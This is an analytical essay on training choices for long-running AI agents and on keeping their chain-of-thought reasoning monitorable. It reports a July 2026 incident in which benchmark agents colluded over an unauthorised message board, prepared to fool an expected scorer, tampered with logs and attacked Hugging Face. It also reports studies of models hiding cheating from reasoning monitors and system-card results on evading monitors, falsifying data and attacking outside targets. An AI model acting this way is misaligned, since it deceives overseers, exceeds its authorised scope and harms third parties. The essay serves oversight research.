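A lab can change this by including tasks it knows to be impossible and giving a point for correctly reporting them as impossible. An agent that is 90% sure a task is impossible would then expect 0.9 points for reporting it, much more than it would expect from cheating. Wrong reports should earn nothing, or the agent may learn to give up on hard tasks. The incentive weakens if cheating gets easier to hide or the agent becomes less sure that the task is impossible, so the lab also has to improve its checks.

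Asking for help works similarly, except that every question takes someone's time. A lab could penalize the agent slightly for each question and heavily for acting without required permission. The agent will learn to guess if the penalty for questions is too large, but with no penalty it may ask about decisions it could safely make alone.

The lab can also limit an agent's scope by restricting which systems it can reach and by training it to respect boundaries it could technically cross. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and Astra did so in none. This is strong evidence that a lab can change this behaviour from one model to the next without making its agents less capable. But OpenAI designed the test after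 the July break-in at Hugging Face, so Astra may do worse in situations that look less like that incident. The result also doesn't show which of the many differences in the models' training caused the change.

### Building systems that do not act

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants labs to invest in AI that doesn't pursue goals in the world. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One develops theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions. Both estimate their own uncertainty. Developers would train the system to explain and predict, so it would not learn to change its surroundings to get more reward. Bengio has founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

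A system like this could help scientists choose between hypotheses. It could also supervise agents that others have built by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause serious harm, and blocking the action if the risk was too high. For an agent that takes 10,000 actions on a project, a false alarm rate of 1% would mean 100 unnecessary interruptions, so a lab could rely on the estimates only if they were very accurate.

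Critics doubt that such systems would be useful enough to compete. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that agents have an advantage in thinking as well as acting, because they can choose which information to gather and which calculations to run. A Scientist AI might recommend an experiment but have to wait for someone to run it, while an agent could run it at once and learn from the result.

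Users could also turn a question-answering system into an agent fairly easily. A short program could query it for the action most likely to achieve a goal, take that action, report the result and repeat. The resulting agent might still be safer than one trained by RL, because its model would have no goals of its own, but it would pursue whatever goal its user supplied. Bengio's proposal therefore needs limits on how people use the system as well as a safe design. The proposal looks most promising as a way to supervise agents, since that use doesn't require everyone to give up agents.

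### The July 2026 incident

The break-in at Hugging Face shows in unusual detail what persistent agents can do together. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructed it from about 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark in which each agent has to exploit a specified software flaw. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are unintentionally impossible to solve in the intended way.

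OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other. On 8 July an agent that had concluded its task was impossible found a way to leave messages for others and asked for ideas. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were using the message board. About 1,200 had joined by 13 July, and roughly 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the unreleased research model, which OpenAI calls a "highly-persistent internal model". The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

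The agents worked out early how to produce the answers ExploitGym required. They held off submitting them because they expected a model to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI used no such check, so the answers would have passed. The agents instead spent days looking for ways to fool the check they expected, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

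Agents in at least 20% of the transcripts showed clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions. In the cases METR examined, the agents said they aimed to deceive the automated scorer, not people. One would expect this from training that rewards results and only sometimes catches cheating. But the benchmark told agents they would fail if they used another method, so the instructions could partly explain their focus on the scorer.

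Their cooperation is harder to explain as each agent pursuing its own score. One agent handed its research to a newcomer with a larger computing budget, and the newcomer then coordinated hundreds of other agents. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results could help the group. Others recruited agents that had little budget left and pressed them to take part.

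When the attack gathered pace, 533 agents were active on the board, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in. Their reasoning showed that they recognised the activity as unethical and outside their tasks, but they expected it to help the group and were generally inclined to help their peers. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and refused. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even given a long time. A lab that tests its agents one at a time could therefore miss what they can do together.

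### Which training choice was responsible

The investigation does not show which part of the training caused this behaviour. METR and OpenAI agreed to leave this question out, OpenAI removed some details of the research model's training from the published report, and the investigators could not run the model. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the transcripts, and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about.

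Rewarding results could have taught the agents to look for any method that passed. Training on impossible tasks could have taught them to cheat if the cheating succeeded. A researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed requests from strangers. Large computing budgets also gave them time to organise. OpenAI has said that agents were already using unauthorised message boards during training in May. If those boards helped them earn rewards, reinforcement learning could have strengthened the habit.

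GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, so the behaviour was not unique to the research model. Its 5% share does not show that it was less inclined to join, because the share also depends on how many Sol agents OpenAI launched and how many found the board.

According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask whether particular RL runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. A full investigation could take weeks or months. A lab could get more direct evidence by training four versions of the same starting model:

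| | No training to collaborate | Training to collaborate |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for results only | Version A | Version B |
| Reward for results and approved steps | Version C | Version D |

The lab would then give all four versions the same mixture of possible and impossible tasks in a sealed environment, with the same budgets and a way to exchange messages. If A and B broke rules much more often than C and D, the lab would have good reason to change the reward. If B and D did worse than A and C, it should look at how it trains agents to collaborate. If only B did badly, the combination would be the problem, and the lab might fix it by changing either one. The lab would need several training runs of each version, since chance differences between runs could otherwise look like effects of the training.

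### What long-running agents are worth

Much valuable work is hard to split into short tasks. An engineer tracing a fault through a large system, or a scientist following up an unexpected result, has to remember what has already failed and change the plan. Agents that can do this could take over whole projects, so that a person wouldn't have to combine the results of short tasks. OpenAI reports that Astra has helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics.

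Safety research also benefits from agents that can work independently. METR's investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, used about $400,000 worth of computation, and say they could not have done a similar investigation in that time without AI agents. The agents made errors that a careful human researcher would mostly have avoided, so better agents would have made the findings more reliable. The Claude agents that made progress on supervising stronger models worked for so many hours that having people watch them closely would have removed much of the benefit.

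Frequent human approval would use up much of the time that agents save. Suppose a person checks a 40-hour project after every half hour of work, and each check takes five minutes. The 80 checks would take almost 7 hours, and someone overseeing ten such projects would spend 67 hours on checks. If agents instead stopped only when they needed new permissions or believed a task was impossible, there might be four checks per project, and checking all ten projects would take just over 3 hours.

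This second arrangement keeps most of the benefit, but it depends on agents stopping at the right moments. The agents in July often knew that they had gone beyond their tasks and continued anyway. A lab that relies on this arrangement therefore has to reward agents for stopping at a boundary, as well as teach them to recognise it, and test whether they still stop when other agents urge them on.

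## Deciding on training methods that affect readable reasoning

If people check an agent's work only a few times in forty hours, they need another way to find out what it did in between and why. For now they mostly read its chain of thought, or have another model read it. A lab can damage this record by changing the model's architecture or rewards, and sometimes just by training a better model.

### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

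Nearly all frontier models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. Each layer combines the previous layer's outputs for the current token and earlier tokens. Information therefore moves up the stack and forward along the text, but never back down the stack. If the top layer computes a useful intermediate result, the bottom layers can't use it until the model outputs a token that records it and then processes that token as input.

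Suppose a problem takes 300 steps, each depending on the one before, and a model has 60 layers that can each do one step. One pass through the layers covers at most 60 steps, so the model has to write down at least four intermediate results before it can answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* compares this text to working memory and argues that transformers must use it for sufficiently hard tasks. It also argues that people can normally understand the text, because pretraining on human writing gives models a strong tendency to use words in their ordinary sense.

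On easier tasks, a model often writes out its reasoning even though it could manage without doing so. This helps monitors, but later training could remove the behavior. It is harder for a model to stop writing out reasoning that it needs for a task. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, cite tests in which models struggled to evade a monitor while also doing tasks they could do well only with a chain of thought.

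This argument doesn't cover every danger. Some harmful acts take little reasoning. For example, an agent with access to a customer database can delete it with one command. A model could also write out the innocent part of a plan and work out the rest internally. And as models become able to do more reasoning in a single pass, fewer tasks will require written reasoning.

### How much a model can do between words

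Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned the argument into a precise measure of opaque serial depth, the longest computation a model can do between readable steps. They break the network into simple operations on at most two numbers each, then look for the longest path from one readable point to the next. Operations that run at the same time count as one step. For example, adding four numbers has a depth of two, because the first step adds two pairs at once and the second adds the results, while adding 1,024 numbers has a depth of only ten.

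For Google's Gemma 3 models, given the longest text each accepts, the calculated upper limits on depth are 4,490 steps for the 1-billion-parameter version and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version. The larger model has 27 times as many parameters, but its limit is only about 2.6 times as high. Doubling the text length adds only 20 steps to that limit.

These figures count elementary operations, and each layer contains many of them. Counting whole layers makes designs easier to compare. The table counts layers for a hypothetical 60-layer model that reasons for 1,000 tokens.

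| Design | Longest path without readable text, in layer-steps |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer, each layer used once | 60 |
| Looped transformer, whole stack run twice | 120 |
| Recurrent network, which passes information between tokens within a layer | About 1,060 |
| Hidden state from the top layer fed back to the bottom at every token | 60,000 |
| Memory that stores internal numbers between conversations | No fixed limit |

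A hidden state is the set of numbers a layer passes on. When a model feeds it from the top layer back to the bottom, each token's 60 layers continue the work of the previous token's 60, so the path grows for as long as the model keeps reasoning. After 1,000 tokens, the path is 60,000 layers long, even if the model also writes a word at each step, because information can travel through the hidden state instead of the words. Looping through the layers twice for each token only doubles the path, to 120 layers. A policy that grouped both designs under "latent reasoning" would miss this 500-fold difference.

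Opaque serial depth measures how much hidden reasoning a model's design allows, which may be much more than the model does. The measure also depends on someone's judgment of what counts as readable. If RL gradually turned a model's words into a code people couldn't understand, its calculated depth would stay the same until an engineer stopped counting the words as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text alone, and considering what kind of text the training encouraged. Training to imitate human writing suggests the text is readable, while strong pressure towards other goals suggests it may not be.

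Their free calculator takes a few seconds to analyse a design. It overestimates the depth of Gemma 3 models by about 28% compared with hand calculations. They also tried it on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its components, and got a depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for a Gemma 3 model of similar active size. But the mixture-of-experts model had only 28 layers, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference came from the experts.

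### What looped models offer

Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open-weight model released in July 2026, is a simple example of looping. Raschka explains in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* that the model passes text through 22 layers, then sends the result through the same 22 again. It does about as much computation as a model with 44 different layers but stores roughly half as many layer weights. Its developers found that a third pass brought too little improvement to justify the extra computation.

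Nanbeige has a depth of 44 layer-steps by the table's measure, less than an ordinary model with 60 layers, so looping alone doesn't make a model less readable than a deep conventional one. But looping lets developers add depth without adding weights. ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking 2.6B, for example, runs 48 layers four times, for a depth of 192.

Some designs also let the operator change the number of passes after training. Raschka describes a 2025 model with two layers at the start, four that it repeats, and two at the end. Its depth is 36 layers with 8 passes and 260 with 64. If a lab tested such a model's monitorability at 8 passes and then ran it at 64 for difficult work, it would have tested the model at about a seventh of the depth it used for that work.

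The commercial case for looping is strong. *SMELT*, a September 2026 paper that Raschka summarises, compared looped and conventional models with the same number of parameters, about the same computation per token and similar memory needs for earlier text. It estimated that looped models reach the same prediction accuracy with 6.8% to 18% less training compute. If a conventional training run cost $1 billion, that would save $68 million to $180 million.

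Raschka also doubts that looping does much to hide reasoning. More capable models often write less because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less. He notes that GPT-5.6 Luna uses about 80% more tokens than the larger GPT-5.6 Sol at similar performance, and he doubts anyone considers Sol that much less interpretable. This is a good reason not to treat short reasoning as evidence of concealment. The concern about serial depth, however, is about what a model could work out unseen if its training encouraged it to.

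There is still little evidence about what looped models do with their extra depth. Wang and colleagues found in a pilot study that small looped models were no harder to monitor overall than ordinary ones. In an August 2026 experiment that Raschka describes, researchers fed the final hidden state back into a 1-billion-parameter model. The model then wrote shorter reasoning on mathematics problems without losing accuracy, but the shortening disappeared after they trained it to follow instructions. Neither result comes from a large agent, the kind of model labs most need to monitor.

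### Rewarding or punishing the reasoning

Training influences how much of its reasoning a model leaves unwritten, within the limit set by its architecture. In 2025 OpenAI tried to stop a reasoning model from cheating on programming tasks by penalising it whenever a second model found an intention to cheat in its chain of thought. The penalty prevented some cheating at first. With more training, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it, so the second model could no longer detect it.

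Google measured a similar effect in a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the reward depended partly on the chain of thought. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. Signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words related to cheating became 61% less common in its reasoning. The share of cheating that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs of cheating rose in proportion to the number of cheats, unmentioned cheats became about four times as common.

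In a comparable run whose reward did not depend on the reasoning, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start. The reward therefore probably caused the change in the other run, although one pair of small runs can't show how large the effect would be in a frontier model.

A model in this position gets a reward for the cheat and a penalty for describing it, so training favours cheating without describing it. Some rewards for reasoning don't create this conflict. Penalising swear words in the model's reasoning about a mathematics problem would remove nothing it needs, and rewarding correct steps could make its reasoning clearer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* accepts that a lab might reasonably give up a little monitorability if supervising the steps made its models much better aligned.

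Avoiding direct rewards for reasoning doesn't remove all the pressure on it. The same weights produce the reasoning and the final answer, so training a model to give pleasant answers can make its reasoning more pleasant too. Monitoring can also create pressure. Suppose developers read the chain of thought to find tasks on which the model cheats, then fix those tasks before the next run. They will fix the ones where the model cheated openly, and the remaining tasks will reward silent cheating. A lab can slow this process by keeping some monitors only for measurement, but it can't act on everything it reads without influencing later models.

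Even training with no obvious link to oversight can make models less monitorable. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) reports this effect in models that were trained to adopt a persona a developer might consider harmless and were not trained to hide anything.

### Pressure for shorter reasoning

Labs have a reason to reward short reasoning, because every token costs money and makes users wait. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, with a reward that favoured shorter reasoning as long as the answer was correct, and measured how this changed the text. Another model rated each chain of thought from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage, meaning whether it contained all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. The researchers combined the two ratings with a geometric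 mean, so a chain that scored 4 for legibility and 1 for coverage would get 2.

After 200 training steps, the average score had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48 on a set of graduate-level science questions, from 3.87 to 3.63 on competition mathematics, and from 3.96 to 3.87 on a broad knowledge test. A lab might accept these modest losses in return for much lower running costs. But the models were answering exam questions, where they had nothing to gain by leaving out a particular thought. An agent under pressure to be brief might drop the sentence explaining why it had disabled a test, since that sentence doesn't help it finish the task.

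### Testing what a monitor can find

A judge's rating shows whether reasoning looks complete, but a lab also needs to know whether a monitor can find specific information in it. In December 2025 OpenAI introduced 13 evaluations with 24 test environments to test this. Some add a hint to the question and check whether a monitor can tell from the chain of thought that the hint affected the answer. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs one of two theorems, and ask the monitor which one the model used. The rest ask the monitor to predict something about the result, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task.

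OpenAI's score multiplies the share of real cases that the monitor catches by the share of other cases that it doesn't flag. A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating and flags 10% of honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

In almost every setting, reading the chain of thought worked much better than looking only at actions and answers. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. OpenAI followed two of its large RL runs and found that monitorability rose early and did not decline much afterward. Results were generally good, but in one test monitors did very poorly at detecting when a model was reasoning about how to please the user.

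To study pretraining, OpenAI trained a family of models with up to a 100-fold difference in pretraining compute and gave them all the same RL tasks. A small model that reasoned at length could often nearly match the ability of a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. A lab could therefore use a smaller model for sensitive work and pay for the extra reasoning. However, OpenAI trained each size only once, and the medium model did not fit the pattern well. OpenAI also did not account for the longer wait for users.

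OpenAI has since released most of the datasets and code so that other developers can run the same tests, and has added results to the system cards of older models such as o3. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report on the models that Britain's AI Security Institute tests before release, and find that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

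### Two proxies and how far to trust them

Monitorability is hard to test on well-behaved models because they rarely do anything worth detecting. Researchers therefore also measure how well models can solve problems without a chain of thought and how well they can control what their chain of thought contains, since either ability could make monitoring fail.

OpenAI published a study of the second ability in March 2026. Researchers gave 13 models instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word, and counted how often the models complied while still working on the task. Success rates ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. Larger models had more control, but control decreased when models reasoned for longer or had more training after pretraining. OpenAI concluded that this ability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time.

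Results from later that year were less reassuring. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examined both abilities across pretraining, architecture, RL and training on text written by other models. It found that RL and training on model-generated text could increase models' control over their chain of thought. According to the summary in *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less*, control rose during RL in models of the same class as GPT-6 Astra. When OpenAI fine-tuned other models on reasoning from a model with more control, those models gained control too.

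The November finding on RL conflicts with the March finding that more training went with less control. Both may be right, since the two studies looked at different models and different training. But a lab that relied on the March result when planning its next model could have been badly wrong, which is a good reason to repeat these tests for every generation of models.

The other proxy depends heavily on pretraining. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 10 equally likely tokens. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining are better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, and that some architecture changes have the same effect. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further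 evidence of a strong correlation.

This is a harder problem than a bad reward or an unusual architecture, because lowering perplexity is the purpose of pretraining. A lab can drop a length penalty and keep almost everything else about its model, but it can't avoid lower perplexity without giving up a better pretrained model. So the lab has to work out how much longer it can rely on the chain of thought, and what it will have ready when it no longer can.

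Neither proxy measures monitorability directly. A model that can solve a problem without text may write out its reasoning anyway, in which case a monitor loses nothing and the proxy would exaggerate the danger. A model that needs text for a difficult task may still omit the one consideration a monitor is looking for, and the proxy would miss that danger.

A model's control over its chain of thought is also an indirect measure of how hard it is to monitor. Reasoning in French on request is a different skill from leaving out an incriminating thought without being asked. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) calls it an open question whether models with more control are harder to monitor, and distinguishes instructions to add something to the reasoning from instructions to suppress something. It also cites a result that supports the measure, in which models with more control were more likely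 to obscure their reasoning after training on documents about monitoring.

According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its chain of thought than any other current model, but nobody knew this when Google released it because the test did not exist yet. OpenAI accepts that both proxies are imperfect but concludes that together they indicate models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. This seems a sensible basis for planning, since the two abilities rise for different reasons and both have been rising, but a lab can't tell from it how quickly monitoring will get worse.

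### Restoring readability through training

Training can make reasoning easier to read as well as harder. Anwar and colleagues propose an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its chain of thought reveals a lot about what it will do. Their method produces several attempts at the same task, then checks how likely each output is after its own chain of thought and after the chains from the other attempts. For example, suppose an output has a probability of 80% after its own chain and 20% after each of three others. The average across all four is 35%, and the model gets a reward because 80% is well above that average. If the output were equally likely after every chain, the reward would be zero, because the text would reveal nothing about the output.

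A model could exploit this reward by inventing a code in which some harmless phrase means "now cheat". To discourage this, the method penalises the model if a given chain of thought starts leading to different outputs. It also concentrates on the least informative chains, which matter most for monitoring. It never shows the model a monitor's verdict, so the model gets no practice at fooling one.

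On the model trained to be brief, this stage recovered 56% of the lost score on science questions while keeping 80% of the savings in reasoning length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% and kept 73% of the savings. A lab that wants shorter reasoning can therefore recover some, but not all, of the lost readability while keeping most of the reduction in length.

They also tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter model they had deliberately trained to cheat on programming tasks and hide the cheating. The table shows the results with and without the penalty for changing what a chain of thought leads to.

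| | Solutions that cheat | Solutions that really work | Cheating the monitor catches | Honest work it wrongly flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Extra training without the penalty | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Extra training with the penalty | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

Before the extra training, about 85% of solutions contained cheating that the monitor missed, compared with about 17% after the full method. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheating, so most of the improvement came from the model cheating less often. The result is useful, but it doesn't show that the model learned to disclose its cheating.

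*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) uses three monitors to compare models with 4 to 24 billion parameters before and after three other kinds of extra training. Ordinary RL can also improve monitorability, but Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) found in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* that the improvement depends strongly on the training data and doesn't happen for every model.

These methods can encourage a model to write out more of its reasoning, but they can't make writing it out necessary for the model to reach an answer. If a lab adopts an architecture that lets a model do 60,000 layer-steps between readable points, any readable reasoning these methods restore will depend entirely on the model's habits. Anwar and colleagues also acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't learn to write reasoning that looks open while keeping the ability to conceal things. A lab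 would have to test for that separately, preferably with testers who try to make the model hide something.

### Reading internal activity instead

Defenders of latent reasoning hope that interpretability tools can reliably replace the chain of thought. If they could, monitoring might even improve, because a monitor could detect considerations that models leave out of their text today.

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders are a promising step in this direction. One model describes in words the internal numbers from some point in Claude's processing. A second model is trained to reconstruct the numbers from that description alone. Because training rewards accurate reconstruction, the description has to contain much of the information in the numbers.

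The reward doesn't check whether each statement in the description is true, so an invented detail can remain if it doesn't harm the reconstruction. A monitor would also have to choose which hidden states to translate, because 1,000 tokens of reasoning in the hypothetical 60-layer model produce 60,000 of them.

In a December 2026 update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, Lindsey reports that the team has found it difficult to fully account for a model's mechanisms, and that translating internal activity into text is proving easier. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools, but the team says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

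Claude also reasons in readable text, so researchers can compare the translations with it. If the chain of thought mentions a plan to cheat and the translation doesn't, they know the tool has missed something. A lab that switched to hidden reasoning before its tools were ready would lose this check. It would do better to develop the tools on models that still write their reasoning, and to switch only after the tools had found problems that researchers had planted and the text did not reveal.

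### What it would take to forgo a small gain

In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum recommended that developers treat monitorability as a key safety feature. They might, for example, decline a change that would make a model slightly more capable but its chain of thought much harder to read. The Forum also advises developers to prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long reasoning, all else equal, at least until interpretability tools provide similar insight.

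To follow this advice, a lab has to measure how the change affects both capability and monitorability before committing to it. It can train pilot models with and without the new method, as it would to test whether two abilities can be separated. It should compare the models at equal ability as well as at equal cost, since a more capable model may write less just because it makes fewer mistakes.

The lab also has to decide in advance what "slightly" and "much" mean. Suppose its current method scores 70% on coding tasks and 0.80 on monitorability. A new method that scores 71% and 0.60 is easy to reject, and one that scores 78% and 0.79 is easy to accept. The Forum's advice doesn't settle whether to accept a method that scores 75% and 0.70. That depends on how heavily the lab relies on reading the chain of thought. A lab whose agents work unsupervised on its training code has more to lose from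 lower monitorability than one whose model answers questions about recipes.

Small losses can also add up. If a lab accepts five changes that each lower a model's monitorability score by 0.03, the score falls from 0.80 to 0.65, even though no single change looked serious. So besides limiting the loss from each change, the lab needs to set a minimum score for the finished model. It should also compare each new model with both the previous one and a fixed earlier one.

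Competition makes it harder for labs to hold back from using these methods. A method that cuts training compute by 10% may save little in a pilot but a great deal in a frontier run. Labs would find it easier to hold back if they could see that others were doing the same. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publishes the full set of indicators that would let outsiders check. The Forum does not recommend publishing the chains of thought, because public scrutiny could push developers to make the reasoning look nice.

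The advice works best for changes that a lab can leave out, such as a length penalty or a feedback loop. When monitorability falls because pretraining has improved, the lab has no separate change to leave out. It can still recover some monitorability, for instance by running a smaller model for longer on sensitive work, asking follow-up questions, or adding a training stage like Anwar and colleagues'. The lab would have to account for the extra compute and work when it decides whether the larger model is worth training.

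## A worked case: the architecture of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model that was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Two days earlier, a news report had said that the company used a new architecture to build it. OpenAI has not published the architecture, so outsiders still cannot tell how much it contributed to the decline in monitorability.

### The first week of September

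On 1 September, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* (2026) reported that Astra used recurrent depth, which means running some of the same layers several times before writing each word. According to an unnamed person with knowledge of the model's development, the technique improved Astra's performance but meant it would reveal less of its thinking. The report added that this was not necessarily a significant problem in Astra itself, and that people inside OpenAI and elsewhere were more worried that developers would adopt the technique and take it much further. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the report in *Astra is hard to monitor*.

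Safety researchers reacted within hours. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines.

Pachocki replied about four hours after the story broke. He wrote that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. He wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He agreed that monitoring the chain of thought was fragile and getting harder, but said the reasons did not depend on changes in architecture. Hashim points out that Pachocki did not deny that Astra used recurrence. The reply reassured some critics, including Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project,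 a forecasting group, who had called the report very bad if true and then called the clarification great news.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, with a system card that reported a substantial decrease in monitorability. Three days later, Pachocki gave three causes for the decrease in his essay. First, models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to separate the reasoning they leave alone from the output they train. Second, models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Third, better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they write no reasoning.

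### What the system card reports

OpenAI compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The first two rows of the table below cover abilities that could make monitoring fail, and the other three cover misbehaviour.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Follows instructions about how to write its reasoning, in chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Length of mathematics problem it solves half the time without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
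| Harmful or unauthorised outcomes in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Looks for a way around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Serious misbehaviour flagged in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |

Britain's AI Security Institute produced the figures in the second row, which are measured in skilled human working time. The institute warned that Astra's figure may be too high if the model had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI ran the office simulation without the instructions that normally tell its agents when to ask for approval. With those instructions, the rates were 8.0% for Sol and 3.0% for Astra.

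OpenAI also ran its standard monitorability tests with three kinds of monitor. A monitor given only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning, mostly because Astra wrote shorter chains that often left out the evidence the monitor needed. The gap narrowed when Astra reasoned longer, though it persisted in a few tests. A monitor given only the models' actions did better on Astra than on Sol, but a monitor given everything, the kind OpenAI uses in practice, generally did worse.

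Astra also evaded monitors more often than Sol when OpenAI told both models to try. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model secretly underperformed on a test. But it found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text, which suggests the danger is mostly limited to misbehaviour that takes little written reasoning.

The decline in monitorability makes some of the alignment results harder to trust, because OpenAI relied on the chain of thought to flag misbehaviour in the coding tasks. If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour, Sol's 73 flags would imply about 91 cases. Astra's 34 flags would imply the same number if the monitor caught only 37% of its cases. The monitor would therefore have to be much worse at catching Astra's misbehaviour to account for the whole improvement, and the office simulation, which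 scores what the models did, also shows a large gain. Astra very probably behaves better than Sol, but the 53% drop in serious flags may overstate the difference.

Outside testers found improvement and remaining problems. In a simulated research task, the evaluation organisation Apollo Research saw Astra falsify data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Astra often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test (in about half of samples at its highest effort setting), so Apollo did not treat low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence of alignment. The AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 samples, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly.

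OpenAI responded to the risks with more monitoring. It now runs a misalignment monitor whenever customers use Astra with tools, which takes significant computing power. Inside the company, a similar system can page staff, who can stop the work. OpenAI treats monitoring as an extra layer of protection and relies mainly on the model's alignment.

Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) compares these opposing trends to a seesaw. To use invented numbers, if a model misbehaves 100 times and the monitor misses 10% of cases, 10 go unnoticed. If its successor misbehaves only 50 times but the monitor misses 30%, 15 go unnoticed. Whether Astra is safer to use than Sol therefore depends on how much misbehaviour monitors miss in real work, and the card's tests give only a rough indication of that.

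### What OpenAI has left open

OpenAI has confirmed that monitorability fell but has not published Astra's design. Raschka thinks it highly likely that Astra uses some form of looping, but notes that Pachocki's statement would also fit a model with up to twice as many ordinary layers. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible, which comes close to confirming the technique. Pachocki promised more details later.

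OpenAI has a reason for secrecy besides its commercial interest. Joshua Achiam, who works there, argued that publishing a frontier model's methods spreads its capabilities to other developers and should therefore require an extraordinary public interest.

Pachocki's factor of two does not show how Astra's depth compares with Sol's. If GPT-4 had 100 layers, a model within a factor of two could have anywhere from 50 to 200. Sol might have 100 and Astra 200, or both might have 200, in which case extra depth could not explain the decline between them.

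Even doubling a model's depth could matter. Researchers have estimated from experiments on open-weight models that making a model 1.3 times as deep doubles the length of problem it can solve without writing anything out. At that rate, doubling the depth would multiply the length by about six, not far from the 8.6-fold increase between Sol and Astra. But the researchers had little confidence in the exact figure, and repeating layers probably helps less than adding new ones.

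It also matters whether Pachocki meant depth per token or over a whole answer. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* explains how the two could differ. A model stores some of its internal results for each token in a cache, which it reads when processing later tokens. To save memory, a looped model with ten passes might keep only five sets of results, so the sixth pass overwrites the first. The first pass on the next token would then read results from the sixth pass on the previous token. Each new token could extend the hidden computation by about five passes, or about 5,000 passes over 1,000 tokens, even though no single token gets more than ten.

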